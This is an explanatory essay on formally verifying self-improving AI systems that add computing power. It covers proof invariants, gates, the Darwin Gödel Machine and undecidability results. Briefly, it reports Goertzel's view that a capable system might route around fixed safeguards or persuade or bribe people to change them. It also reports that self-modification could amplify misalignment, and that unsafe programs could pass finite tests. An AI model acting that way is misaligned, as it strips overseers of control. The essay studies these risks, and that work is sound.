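# Formal verification of AI systems that add their own computing power

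## What would it mean to verify a self-improving system in advance?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement in every case that a mathematical model of it covers. A self-improving AI system changes its own program, or writes the program that will replace it, in order to work better. Under some proposals for making such systems safe, designers would prove, before the system starts, that every program it may ever run is safe. To do that, they must first determine which programs those are. If the system also gains computing power, it can run programs that nobody considered when the designers wrote their proof, and it is not obvious that anyone could have identified the full set beforehand.

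### A short program and its proof

One example is a program that hands out memory from a pool of L units. It keeps one number, `used`, for the units handed out so far, and ignores any request that would take the total over L.

```
used = 0
for each request r:
    if used + r <= L:
        used = used + r
```

A specification is the precise requirement that a program has to meet. Here, the requirement is that `used` never falls below zero or exceeds L, for every limit L of zero or more and every sequence of requests (whole numbers, zero or more). Testing cannot establish this, because there are infinitely many sequences to try.

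A proof can cover any number of requests by using an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. The invariant here is 0 ≤ `used` ≤ L. It holds at the start, when `used` is zero. If it holds when a request r arrives, there are two cases. If `used` + r is greater than L, the program changes nothing, so the condition still holds. Otherwise the new value is `used` + r, which is at most L, and at least zero because neither term is negative. Every step therefore preserves the condition, and by induction it holds after every request.

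The proof treats L as a symbol, so it covers a pool of any size. But it assumes a hardware model, a mathematical description of the machine, in which whole numbers can grow without limit. Many real machines store a whole number in 32 bits, and on some of them a sum above 2,147,483,647 wraps round to a negative value. If L and `used` are both two billion on such a machine, a request for two billion more produces a sum of −294,967,296, which is below L, so the program grants it. This can happen even though the proof is valid, because the hardware model doesn't match the machine.

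The hardware model is part of the trusted base, which is all the software, hardware and assumptions that must be right for a proof to mean anything. For this reason, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, treats formal proofs about general AI as very strong evidence rather than certainty. The specification can also be wrong, in which case even a perfect proof does not make the system safe. A memory limit is easy to specify, but MIRI argues that the requirements for a general-purpose AI system are harder to write down because people will use it in an ever wider range of settings.

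### Checking proofs and accepting programs

Thinking of the invariant took far more ingenuity than confirming that it works, and the same gap between finding a proof and checking one appears throughout the subject. In a fully formal proof, each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule on a fixed list. A proof checker is a small program that checks each line, so its work grows roughly with the length of the proof. Finding the proof is a search. A proof 100 symbols long, in an alphabet of 20 symbols, is one string among about 10^130. Good search methods skip nearly all of these, but nobody knows a method that finds short proofs quickly whenever they exist. The checker's result doesn't depend on where the proof came from, so a proof that passes is worth as much from an erratic AI system as from a careful mathematician.

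A self-improving system needs a gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects each program the system might adopt as its next version or as a part of itself. A gate is sound if it never accepts a program that fails the requirement, and complete if it never rejects one that meets it. Either property alone is trivial to achieve, because a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete.

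Even the memory pool involves a trade-off between soundness and completeness. A gate that accepts only the four lines above, word for word, is sound, at least under the proof's hardware model. But it also rejects a version whose test is `r <= L - used`, which meets the same specification and does not overflow on the 32-bit machine, since L − `used` always lies between 0 and L. An incomplete gate can therefore block improvements, including some that would make the system safer. Unsoundness is worse, because a bad program that gets through may then run the gate. MIRI makes a similar distinction between parts of a system. Occasional errors in a self-written speech module may be tolerable, but the module that approves self-modifications needs much stronger assurance.

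### Changing the program, changing the machine

The vocabulary of self-improvement is not quite settled. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) uses "self-modification" for changes that leave the underlying algorithm alone, such as when some computer viruses rewrite their code to disguise themselves. He uses "self-improvement" for tuning and optimisation, where returns soon diminish. He reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that gets better at improving itself and might replace its original algorithm with a quite different one several times.

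For verification, it is more convenient to use "self-modification" in the looser sense of any change that a system makes to its own program. The successor is the program that replaces the current version. Because a proof is about a particular program, even a change to the program's text that doesn't affect its behavior requires the verifier to show that the old proof still applies.

Yampolskiy does not count buying more memory as recursive improvement, because the purchase leaves the system no better at improving itself. To qualify, the system would have to engineer a faster type of memory. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, divides hardware improvement into faster serial computation, more hardware working in parallel, specialised accelerators and new types of electronic component. For someone maintaining a proof about the system, buying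 hardware can matter as much as inventing it, so it helps to group hardware changes by how they affect a program.

A faster chip runs the same programs with the same results, but finishes more computations in a given time. More memory lets programs finish that would previously have run out of room. Using more machines in parallel can make the order of events vary from run to run. Suppose two machines share the pool above, with L at 100 and `used` at 90, and each receives a request for 10 units. Both may find that 90 + 10 is within the limit before either has recorded its grant, bringing the total granted to 110. A new kind of chip can even change the result of a single instruction, for instance by rounding fractions differently.

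### A list, a language or a property

Designers can fix a set of programs in advance by listing its members, defining a language in which the members must be written, or naming a property that the members must share. Each method lets the designers prove different things before the system starts. The notation φ(P) means that program P meets the specification.

The designers prove φ for each program on a list P₁, …, Pₙ. Once the system is running, it only has to check whether a candidate is on the list, and new hardware doesn't make the list longer. However, the system can choose only among programs that its designers already had. A rule can generate a far longer list, such as every program of at most 1,000 bits, but that list has about 2 × 10^301 entries. Yampolskiy describes a similar brute-force approach to self-improvement, in which the system considers all strings of source code up to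 some size and selects one that it can prove to be an improvement. He considers this infeasible in practice.

Defining the set of candidate programs by a language allows the set to be infinite. Suppose that programs in some restricted language can obtain memory only by sending requests to the pool program. A program in this language may be of any length and perform many kinds of computation, but it can affect the pool only through a sequence of requests, and the invariant holds for every sequence. A single proof then establishes φ(P) for every P in the language, including programs that nobody has written yet. At run time, the gate only has to check mechanically that the candidate's text obeys the rules of the language. The gate is incomplete because it rejects safe programs that break those rules. The language also has to rule out behavior relevant to the safety requirement. The set of all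 Python programs is well defined, but hardly any safety requirement holds for all of them, because Python is Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computable process.

Defining the set of programs by a property gives the widest set but the least information about its members. "All programs that never hold more than L units of memory" is precise from the first day and includes programs in languages that do not exist yet. If the property is simply the specification, then the statement that every member of the set is safe is true by definition and unhelpful. The designers still have to determine whether a given candidate belongs to the set. They can hope to prove beforehand that their gate G is sound, meaning that for every program P, if G accepts P, then φ(P). They would then know that G accepts no unsafe program, but not which programs it will accept or whether any of them will be useful.

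A claim to have "verified the system in advance" is therefore ambiguous. The designers may have proved something about each program, about a whole language, or only about the procedure that will judge new programs. In the last case, no program counts as verified until the procedure has accepted it. All three readings assume that the system cannot bypass or rewrite the procedure.

### Self-improvement and hardware in 2026

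*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example so far of self-rewriting software, which tests its changes by experiment instead of proving that they help. Its name and starting point come from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice. For example, whether a new testing tool helps a coding agent depends on the language model that drives the agent, and a tool that suits one setup may work poorly in another.

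Their system starts with a single coding agent, written in Python around a language model whose weights stay frozen. In each round it picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent analyses logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code. The new agent then attempts 10 programming tasks, a further 50 if it can still edit code, and up to 200 in all if it ranks among the best. Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

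This procedure is neither sound nor complete as a gate for any safety requirement, and its designers did not intend it to be. It admits any agent that compiles and can still edit code, even one that scores worse than its parent, and the best agent's lineage includes two such drops in score. This leniency helps exploration, but if safety were the requirement, it would let a failing program become the ancestor of all later ones. Zhang and colleagues saw no harmful behaviour in their agents, but they warn that if benchmarks leave out properties such as safety, the loop could amplify misalignment from generation to generation. They relied on protections outside the program: isolated sandboxes, strict limits on time and resources, little network access, and a selection procedure that the agents could not alter.

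Other systems take self-modification further. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can modify the procedure that makes their modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools in the middle of a job. This leaves a verifier very little time to check a change before the agent uses it.

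At the leading companies, improving AI still depends on people, but AI does more and more of the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that human researchers remain in control of the process. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, an uncertain estimate, as CNA reported in *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet, fully on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.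 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine much of the basis for these findings.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. For the total stock of chips, Jason Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also for Epoch AI, that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

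New kinds of chip account for much of the difference. Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the agent capacity in mid-2026 but only half of the peak computing power, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the estimate. These capacities are calculated, and in a test with one model, Blackwell hardware delivered about half the predicted throughput.

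Companies, rather than AI systems, buy this hardware. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft had $230 billion in capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026 alone. An agent with access to a cloud account can rent extra machines, within the limits of its operator's account and permissions, but the Darwin Gödel Machine could not do even that. A system that adds hardware at will and redesigns itself to use it remains a projection from two trends, hardware growth and self-redesign, that people still have to connect. But proofs run into difficulty before such a system exists, because designers who proved a theorem for last year's machines have to check whether it holds on this year's, no matter who ordered them.

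## Does more computing power enlarge the set of programs to be checked?

Set out in steps, the argument that added hardware defeats verification in advance runs as follows.

1. To verify the system in advance, the designers must fix, before it starts, a set that includes every program it may come to run.
2. The system will gain hardware after it starts.
3. With the added hardware, it can run programs that it could not run before.
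4. Some of these programs will serve its purposes better than any that the original hardware could run, so the system will have reason to adopt them.
5. The designers cannot foresee which programs those will be.
6. Therefore the designers cannot fix, before the system starts, a set that includes every program it may come to run.

The conclusion also requires the assumption that designers can include a program in a set only if they have foreseen it. This is true of a list written by hand. But a person can define the set of even numbers without having thought of 7,318,442, and designers might likewise define a set of programs by choosing a language or a property. The argument depends mainly on this assumption, though the premises about hardware also matter because they determine how much a list would leave out.

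### Where the premises come from

Writers on self-improving AI have tended to use these premises separately and for other purposes. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) state the hardware premise, that an AI running on general-purpose computers will be able to add more of them. They add that it can improve its software by continuing the work of its human engineers. They use these points to explain why a machine of roughly human ability would probably soon surpass people. The paper also calls for systems whose human-friendly values provably survive recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy and Fox distrust rules that merely restrict what a machine does, partly because it will meet situations that nobody used in programming, training or testing it. Their worry about unforeseen inputs is similar to the worry about unforeseen programs, but not the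 same.

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) lists several ways in which AI systems could suddenly become far more numerous or intelligent. They might use fast hardware to develop faster hardware, or a conceptual breakthrough might let them run on far less hardware than before. Either would enlarge the set of programs that a system can run. If a discovery cut the memory that every program needs to a tenth, the same machine could run programs that previously needed up to ten times its memory. Forbidding the system to acquire hardware therefore does not stop the set from growing.

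Ben Goertzel has looked for a design for an AI system that keeps its goals however much its programs change. His blog post *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010) divides such a system into replaceable and fixed parts. The replaceable parts are an operating program that controls the system's actions, a searcher that looks for better programs, and a predictor that estimates what each candidate would lead to. A fixed metaprogram chooses the replacements. A hard-wired tester grades new predictors on past events, and a goal evaluator outside the system scores possible futures. The title refers to this evaluator, which Goertzel compares to a parent who keeps reminding a child of its goals.

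The searcher doesn't work from a list, and Goertzel points out that the fixed structure doesn't limit the AI's algorithmic information content, roughly the length of the shortest complete description of the AI. He conjectures that the system would preserve the structure if doing so is among its goals, the evaluator works correctly and no one "messes with the underlying hardware". He worked out part of a proof but published the idea without one. He doesn't say whether a system that adds processors to itself would violate the hardware condition.

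GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture) has the same aims. Goertzel's *GOLEM* (2014), a journal version of a manuscript that Sotala and Yampolskiy date to 2010, argues informally that the design may preserve its initial goals while radically improving its general intelligence. Engineers could wrap it around various AI systems, but they would need a great deal of computing power. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the organisation that became MIRI, Goertzel called GOLEM his best attempt at an ideal design if computing resources were no constraint. He said it was unclear whether it would ever be feasible to build.

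*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) contains a strong version of the premise about foresight, though neither speaker makes the argument from added hardware. Goertzel compares people who see a superhuman mind as an optimiser to a dog that sees humans as an "eating and mating power". He expects human concepts to explain little of such a mind's internal structure. If he is right, designers could not describe the programs in question, let alone list them. Still, a specification doesn't always have to describe how a program works inside. For example, a limit of L units of memory applies just as well to a program that nobody understands.

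In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) wants systems to upgrade their software and hardware in ways that their earlier versions "would not have foreseen", while preserving invariants such as stable goals. He considers this problem impossible to solve fully in any general and realistic way. He also rejects making some parts immutable, which his 2010 design relied on. He argues that the adaptable parts will often find ways around the fixed ones, and that a capable system could persuade or bribe somebody to change them. He instead proposes metagoals, which are goals about how the system manages its goals, and hopes for a strong bias toward stability rather than an absolute guarantee.

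The mathematics behind the metagoals, which Goertzel sketches without full proofs, does not require listing programs. One of his tools, the contraction mapping theorem, applies to a function F that sends each point of a suitable space to a point of the same space and multiplies the distance between any two points by at most some fixed number below 1. Applying F repeatedly from any starting point then leads toward the same final point. With F(x) = x/2 + 1, starting at 10 gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on toward 2. If every round of self-modification acted this way on the probabilities of the system's states, the system would settle down whatever programs it tried along the way.

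The theorem assumes that X stays the same, but new memory adds states to it. One would have to either show that the modifications still contract distances in the larger space or start with a space that includes the states of every future machine.

### How quickly the possibilities multiply

A memory of n bits has 2^n possible states, since every added bit doubles the number. The number of functions that a program might compute grows much faster. A function that takes n bits as input and returns yes or no has 2^n possible inputs and can return either answer for each, so there are 2^(2^n) such functions. That is 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) functions for 5 input bits and 2^64 (about 1.8 × 10^19) for 6. A computer that examined a billion functions per second would need just over four seconds for the 5-bit functions and about 585 years for the 6-bit ones.

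Adding one bit to a function's input doubles the memory needed to store a table of its answers. If each answer is one bit, a table covering every 5-bit input takes up 32 bits, and a table covering every 6-bit input takes up 64. Doubling the memory squares the number of possible tables, while adding a single bit of memory only doubles it. One gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, has 2^8,000,000,000 possible states, a number with about 2.4 billion digits, and two gigabytes have the square of that.

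There were already too many programs to check one by one before the system gained any hardware, and moving from one gigabyte to two only adds more. Nearly all the tables in the count are useless patterns, which a system looking for a better version of itself has no reason to adopt. The count therefore supports the premise that a larger machine can run more programs, but not the premise that the system will have reason to run the new ones.

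### How a useless algorithm becomes the best one

Comparing algorithms gives better support for that premise. Suppose two algorithms solve the same problem. For an input of size n, algorithm A takes 10n² steps and algorithm B takes 1,000,000n. The largest input each can handle depends on how many steps the machine can perform in the time available.

| Steps available | Largest n for A | Largest n for B |
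|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 10^11 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10^13 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

With 10^9 steps, A handles problems ten times as large as B does, so there is no reason to use B. Designers listing the worthwhile programs for that machine could reasonably have left B off. With 10^13 steps, B handles problems ten times as large as A does. If a system started at 10^9 steps and its computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the pace that Josh You estimated for the AI chips sold each quarter, B would match A after about five years and handle problems ten times as large after about ten.

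In the late 1980s, researchers were already training convolutional neural networks, a type suited to images, to read handwritten digits. Other methods did better on large collections of photographs until 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Their network had 60 million adjustable numbers, and training it took five to six days on two graphics processors. Hardware was one cause of the improvement, and another was that ImageNet supplied far more labelled photographs than earlier researchers had.

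A designer in 1990 could have listed convolutional networks as a promising method. But nobody then could have foreseen the particular program, because the 60 million numbers that largely determine what it does came out of training.

Some neglected algorithms will stay useless on any hardware anyone could build. In 2021 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published a method for multiplying large whole numbers. In their proof, they use it in place of older methods only for numbers with more than 2^(1729^12) bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Designers who can put an upper limit on a system's future hardware can therefore rule out some algorithms, even if they can't predict which of the others it will adopt.

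### One proof for every size

The main reply to the argument is that a proof by induction can cover infinitely many cases without listing them. The proof about the memory pool in the previous section covers every limit L and every sequence of requests. If each request is a whole number below 2^32, there are 2^64 possible sequences of just two requests, the same 1.8 × 10^19 that would take a computer 585 years to check at a billion per second. The proof covers all of them in a few lines, and it doesn't get longer with a trillion requests or a larger pool.

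Induction works on programs as well as on inputs, so a proof can also cover the new programs that a larger machine brings. Suppose that a program in a tiny language is any finite sequence of instructions, each of which adds 2 to x, doubles x, or squares x. Suppose also that x starts as an even whole number and that the specification requires it to stay even. Each instruction keeps an even number even, so by induction on the number of instructions, every program meets the specification, however long it is.

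This language has about 1.2 × 10^19 programs with exactly 40 instructions. The designers can't predict which of them a system would choose, but they don't need to, because three short calculations cover them all. No capable AI system could do its work in such a limited language. The example shows only that designers can prove something about a program without foreseeing it.

### Any number of machines

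Operators often expand their hardware by adding machines of the same kind. Parameterised verification tries to prove a design correct for any number N of components at once. This is useful for the memory pool because two machines sharing it could both grant the last 10 units, each without seeing the other's grant. One remedy is to arrange the machines in a ring and give one of them a token. A machine may use the pool only while it holds the token, and it must finish recording its grant before passing the token to its neighbour.

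The invariant is that exactly one machine holds the token. This is true at the start, and the only step that moves the token takes it from one machine and gives it to the next, so the number of holders never changes. This reasoning applies to any number of machines, N. It assumes that no machine breaks down while holding the token and that the network never loses or duplicates it.

Somebody had to think of this invariant. Engineers would prefer an algorithm that took any design and any specification and determined whether the design meets it for every N. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no such algorithm exists. They relied on Alan Turing's result of 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. For any program M, one can write a design whose version with N components imitates the first N steps of M and raises an alarm if M halts. The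 alarm stays silent for every N only if M never halts. So an algorithm that could verify every such design could also solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. (Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950 sets a related limit for logical statements about all finite structures.)

The argument from added hardware has some mathematical support here. For any particular N, the design has finitely many states, so a computer could in principle check them all and settle the question. But Apt and Kozen showed that no general algorithm can settle it for every design when the answer has to cover every N. People can still prove a particular design correct for every N, as the token ring proof does.

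Some families of designs also have a cut-off, a number of components beyond which no new errors can appear. If a computer checks every size up to the cut-off and finds no error, the design is correct for all larger sizes too. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi proved in 1995 that rings of identical machines have small cut-offs when the token carries no data. For a requirement about pairs of machines, such as a rule that no two ever use the pool at once, it is enough to check rings of up to four machines. If each machine has ten possible states, including whether it holds the token, a ring of four has at most 10,000 combined states. A laptop can check those in well under a second, and the result applies to a data centre with 100,000 machines.

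Suppose, however, that a self-improving system finds that its ring works faster if the token also carries a little data. The cut-off theorem would still apply if the system added any number of machines to the original ring, but this small redesign takes the ring outside the family that the theorem covers. Ichiro Suzuki showed in 1988 that no general method can verify rings of this new kind for every N.

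### Consequences for a list, a language and a property

The argument succeeds against a list, because designers can't list the programs that will best suit hardware they know nothing about. This doesn't make the system unsafe, since the gate can keep rejecting everything that is not on the list, but it does limit performance. If the list contains algorithm A but not B, the system can handle only problems a tenth as large as it otherwise could with 10^13 steps, and a hundredth as large with 10^15. The gate remains sound, but its incompleteness limits performance more as computing power grows, so the operators will be under growing pressure to extend the list or do without it.

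The argument mostly does not apply to a language, which contains programs of every length from the start, including those too long for any existing machine. A proof by induction covers them all. New hardware changes which of these programs the system can run without changing the language. The designers still need a hardware model that fits the new machine, and they cannot be sure that the language includes the best program for it. For example, the family of rings with a cut-off excludes the faster ring whose token carries data. If the best program is missing, the designers face the same choice as with a list, though probably less often.

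Whether more computing power matters for a property depends on whether the property involves the machine. The requirement that x stays even concerns only what a program computes, so a faster processor doesn't affect it. But whether a program is harmless can depend on the machine's speed. A program that tries every key of DES, an old encryption standard with 2^56 (about 7.2 × 10^16) possible keys, would take about 2,300 years at a million keys per second, so a reviewer might reasonably judge it harmless. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine that tested some 90 billion keys per second, fast enough to complete the search in about nine days.

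If the specification forbids programs that can break DES within a year, this program meets it on the slow machine but fails it on the fast one, with no change to its code. Adding hardware can thus make a program unsafe after the gate has accepted it, a problem that the six-step argument leaves out. One response is to include the hardware in the statement to be proved, writing φ(P, H) for "program P meets the specification on hardware H", and to require a proof for every H up to some limit. The operators would then have to keep the hardware within that limit or have the gate recheck every program before they exceed it.

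If the property doesn't involve the machine, proving in advance that the gate is sound covers the new candidate programs too. But the system may not be able to find proofs for the programs that would make the best use of its new hardware.

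## Do the undecidability theorems rule out verification in advance?

If the candidates can be any programs in a Turing-complete language, then for most safety requirements no gate can be sound, complete and always reach an answer, however much hardware it runs on. The theorems behind this are decades old and not in dispute. They concern methods that have to work for every program, whereas designers need proofs only about the programs that their own system may run. So the theorems don't justify several writers' conclusion that nobody can verify an advanced AI system in advance.

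### The halting problem

The halting problem is to find an algorithm that determines, for any program and any input, whether the program halts on that input or runs forever. Turing proved that no such algorithm exists.

Suppose somebody had written one, as a function `halts(p, x)` that returns true if program p halts on input x and false if it doesn't. A program is a piece of text, so it can serve as an input, even to itself. A programmer could then write this:

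```
def g(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

Running g on its own text leads to a contradiction. If g halts, then `halts(g, g)` returns true and g loops forever. If g does not halt, then `halts(g, g)` returns false and g halts. So nobody can write `halts`. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives the same proof in terms of numbered functions.

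Running a program until it halts confirms that it halts. A computer could therefore list all the programs that halt by running more and more programs for longer and longer and printing each one when it finishes. But no algorithm can list all the programs that run forever. If one could, the halting problem could be solved by waiting to see which of the two lists a given program appeared on.

### Rice's theorem

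In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to nearly everything one might want to know about a program's behaviour. His theorem covers properties of the function a program computes, meaning which answer, if any, the program gives to each input. Never answering 7 is such a property, but having fewer than 100 lines is not, because a long program and a short one can give all the same answers. If some programs have a given property of the function and others lack it, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has that property.

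The proof shows that a perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem. Call a program safe if it answers every input and never answers 7. For any program M and input x, write a new program:

```
def c(y):
    run M on x
    return 0
```

If M halts on x, c answers 0 to every input and is safe. If M runs forever, c never answers and is unsafe. An algorithm that could determine whether c is safe could therefore determine whether M halts on x. For other properties, the general proof replaces 0 with the answers of a program that has the property. If a program that never answers has the property, the proof instead uses a program that lacks it.

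A gate for a Turing-complete language therefore has to be unsound, incomplete or sometimes unable to answer. Designers who care about safety would normally give up completeness. Programmers already use tools that try to prove that a program halts and return "unknown" when they fail. These tools have succeeded on real software such as Windows device drivers. A gate can treat "unknown" as a rejection. Rice's theorem implies that such a gate will reject some safe programs, but not that it will reject many, or any that the system needs.

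The theorem also doesn't apply to every language. Every program in the tiny language of the previous section keeps x even, so deciding whether a given program does takes no work.

### Finite machines and Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Turing and Rice assumed unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with n bits of memory and no outside input has only 2^n possible states, so after at most 2^n steps it has either halted or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will loop forever. An algorithm can therefore decide whether a given program halts on that machine, but it may need far too many steps to be practical.

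If the hardware can grow without limit, verifying a claim means showing that it holds for every finite size. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 applies to this problem. The theorem is about structures, which are sets of elements with relations between them. For example, the machines in a data centre form a structure with the relation "a can send messages to b". A first-order sentence is a statement built from such relations using "and", "or", "not", "for every element" and "there is an element". "Every machine can send messages to some machine" is a first-order sentence that is true in some data centres and false in others. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure without also listing some that are not.

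For each program M, the usual proof constructs a sentence that describes a run of M from start to halt, including the contents of its memory at each step. This sentence is true in some finite structure exactly when M halts, so its negation is true in every finite structure exactly when M runs forever. An algorithm that listed all sentences true in every finite structure would therefore give us a list of the programs that never halt, which is impossible.

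Kirst and Larchey-Wendling (2021), in *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq*, checked a version of the proof with Coq, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. They point out that no system of proof rules can prove all the sentences true in every finite structure without also proving some that aren't. The theorem requires a relation between at least two elements, such as "can send messages to". If the sentences mention only properties of single elements, such as "is switched on", an algorithm can decide all of them.

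### All finite hardware at once

Several papers have applied these theorems to AI. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reports a 2026 proof by Agarwal that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial alignment property for Turing-complete AI architectures. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) comes closest of these to the problem of added hardware. In it, Gumbau Mezquita argues that no verifier for a general AI system can be sound, complete and fast, even if the system is restricted to finite hardware.

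He accepts that a verifier can check one fixed finite machine by exhaustive search, but the search may take far too long, as in chess, which he estimates has about 10^44 positions. He argues that Trakhtenbrot's theorem makes it undecidable whether a safety claim holds for all possible finite hardware configurations. He is arguing partly against a proposal by Melo and colleagues, in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), to build AI only from programs that are certain to halt.

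His result is correct about a method for deciding all safety claims, but designers usually have only one claim, or a few, to check. It makes no sense to call a single yes-or-no question undecidable, because either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" answers it correctly. The designers don't know which program is right, but they can find out from a proof.

For example, suppose that a data centre ranks its machines in a strict linear order. This means that no machine outranks itself, that if a outranks b and b outranks c, then a outranks c, and that of any two different machines, one outranks the other. The claim is that in every data centre with a finite, nonzero number of machines, some machine outranks all the rest.

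The proof starts at any machine. If that machine doesn't outrank all the others, then some other machine outranks it, so we move to that one and repeat. Each machine on this path outranks every earlier one, so the path can never return to a machine it has visited, since that machine would then outrank itself. With N machines, the path must stop after at most N − 1 moves, and it can stop only at a machine that outranks all the rest. If the designers let only the top-ranked machine hand out memory, there will always be one to do it, however many machines the data centre has.

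This claim is a first-order sentence, and it is false for some infinite structures, such as the whole numbers ordered by size, which have no greatest member. So the proof depends on finiteness, which is the setting of Trakhtenbrot's theorem. Kirst and Larchey-Wendling prove a closely related result in the same Coq development, that a descending chain in a finite strict order can't be longer than the number of elements.

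A check that covers configurations of every size can succeed, as the token ring proof in the previous section does, although Gumbau Mezquita treats every such check as an instance of Trakhtenbrot's problem. Trakhtenbrot's theorem also does not apply if the designers cap the hardware, because there are then only finitely many configurations, though probably too many to search.

### Does safety survive self-modification?

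The second half of Gumbau Mezquita's argument concerns systems that change their own programs. He represents self-modification by a transition operator Φ, a computable rule that turns the text of any program into the text of its successor. Starting from a program x₀, the system runs x₁ = Φ(x₀), then x₂ = Φ(x₁), and so on. He requires that if two programs compute the same function, their successors also compute the same function as each other. Many real systems would not meet this condition, because a coding agent's changes to its own code depend on how the code is written.

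His Theorem 7 makes two further assumptions:

- A program that never answers counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program matches its successor in safety, meaning that both are safe or both are unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property, which some programs have and others lack. The program that never answers has it, and the safe program with an unsafe successor lacks it.

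Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that an algorithm can certify that a system will stay safe only if the system eventually stops changing what it computes. He adds that a system that has stopped changing in this way is no longer general, and calls this the Safety-Generality Dichotomy.

The theorem holds, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Take the safety requirement used above, that a program must answer every input and never answer 7. Let the successor of any program be a program that does the same computation and then adds 2 to the answer. This rule meets all the conditions of Theorem 7:

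- If two programs give the same answers, they still do after each adds 2.
- A program that never answers has a successor that never answers, and both are unsafe.
- The program that always answers 5 is safe, but its successor always answers 7.

So no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether adding 2 leaves its safety unchanged. But if the system starts with the program that always answers 0, the next program always answers 2, the one after that always answers 4, and so on. Zero is even, and adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, so by induction every program in the sequence gives an even answer. Since 7 is odd, every program is safe, even though no two compute the same function. Designers could write this proof before the system starts, and it would cover infinitely many modifications.

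The proof uses evenness as the invariant because evenness is a stronger condition than safety and the rule preserves it. The rule doesn't preserve safety itself, since it turns the safe program that answers 5 into an unsafe one.

Gumbau Mezquita could rightly reply that a program with only one answer is not general. The example shows that continual change doesn't prevent certification, but it leaves open whether anyone can certify a capable system. A real self-improving system would choose its modifications by search and experiment instead of by a rule as simple as adding 2, so its designers would need an invariant that holds whichever modification it chooses.

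He also concludes, more narrowly, that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will have a safe successor. Whether this is true depends on the operator. In his own example of an operator that meets the conditions, a program is safe if it answers every input, and its successor answers no input except possibly 0. Every safe program then has an unsafe successor, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is correct for these programs.

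His narrower conclusion is true for the rule that adds 2. For any program M, we can write a program that takes a number y, runs M for y steps, and answers 5 if M has halted by then and 0 if it hasn't. This program always answers and never answers 7, so it is safe. Its successor answers 7 to some input if and only if M halts, so an algorithm that could tell whether the successor is safe would solve the halting problem. So no method can tell for every safe program whether its successor under this rule is safe, even though a short proof works for the sequence that starts at 0.

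### Tests and supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that if a verifier accepts any program that gives correct answers to a fixed, finite set of inputs, it will accept some program that gives wrong answers to other inputs. A self-modifying system could therefore pass every round of tests and be unsafe in every round. This limit applies to benchmark scores like those that guide the Darwin Gödel Machine.

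He then extends the warning to every verifier that finishes in finite time, arguing that it can inspect only a finite part of the program's behaviour. But a verifier can also analyse the program's code, which is how the proof about the memory pool covers every sequence of requests.

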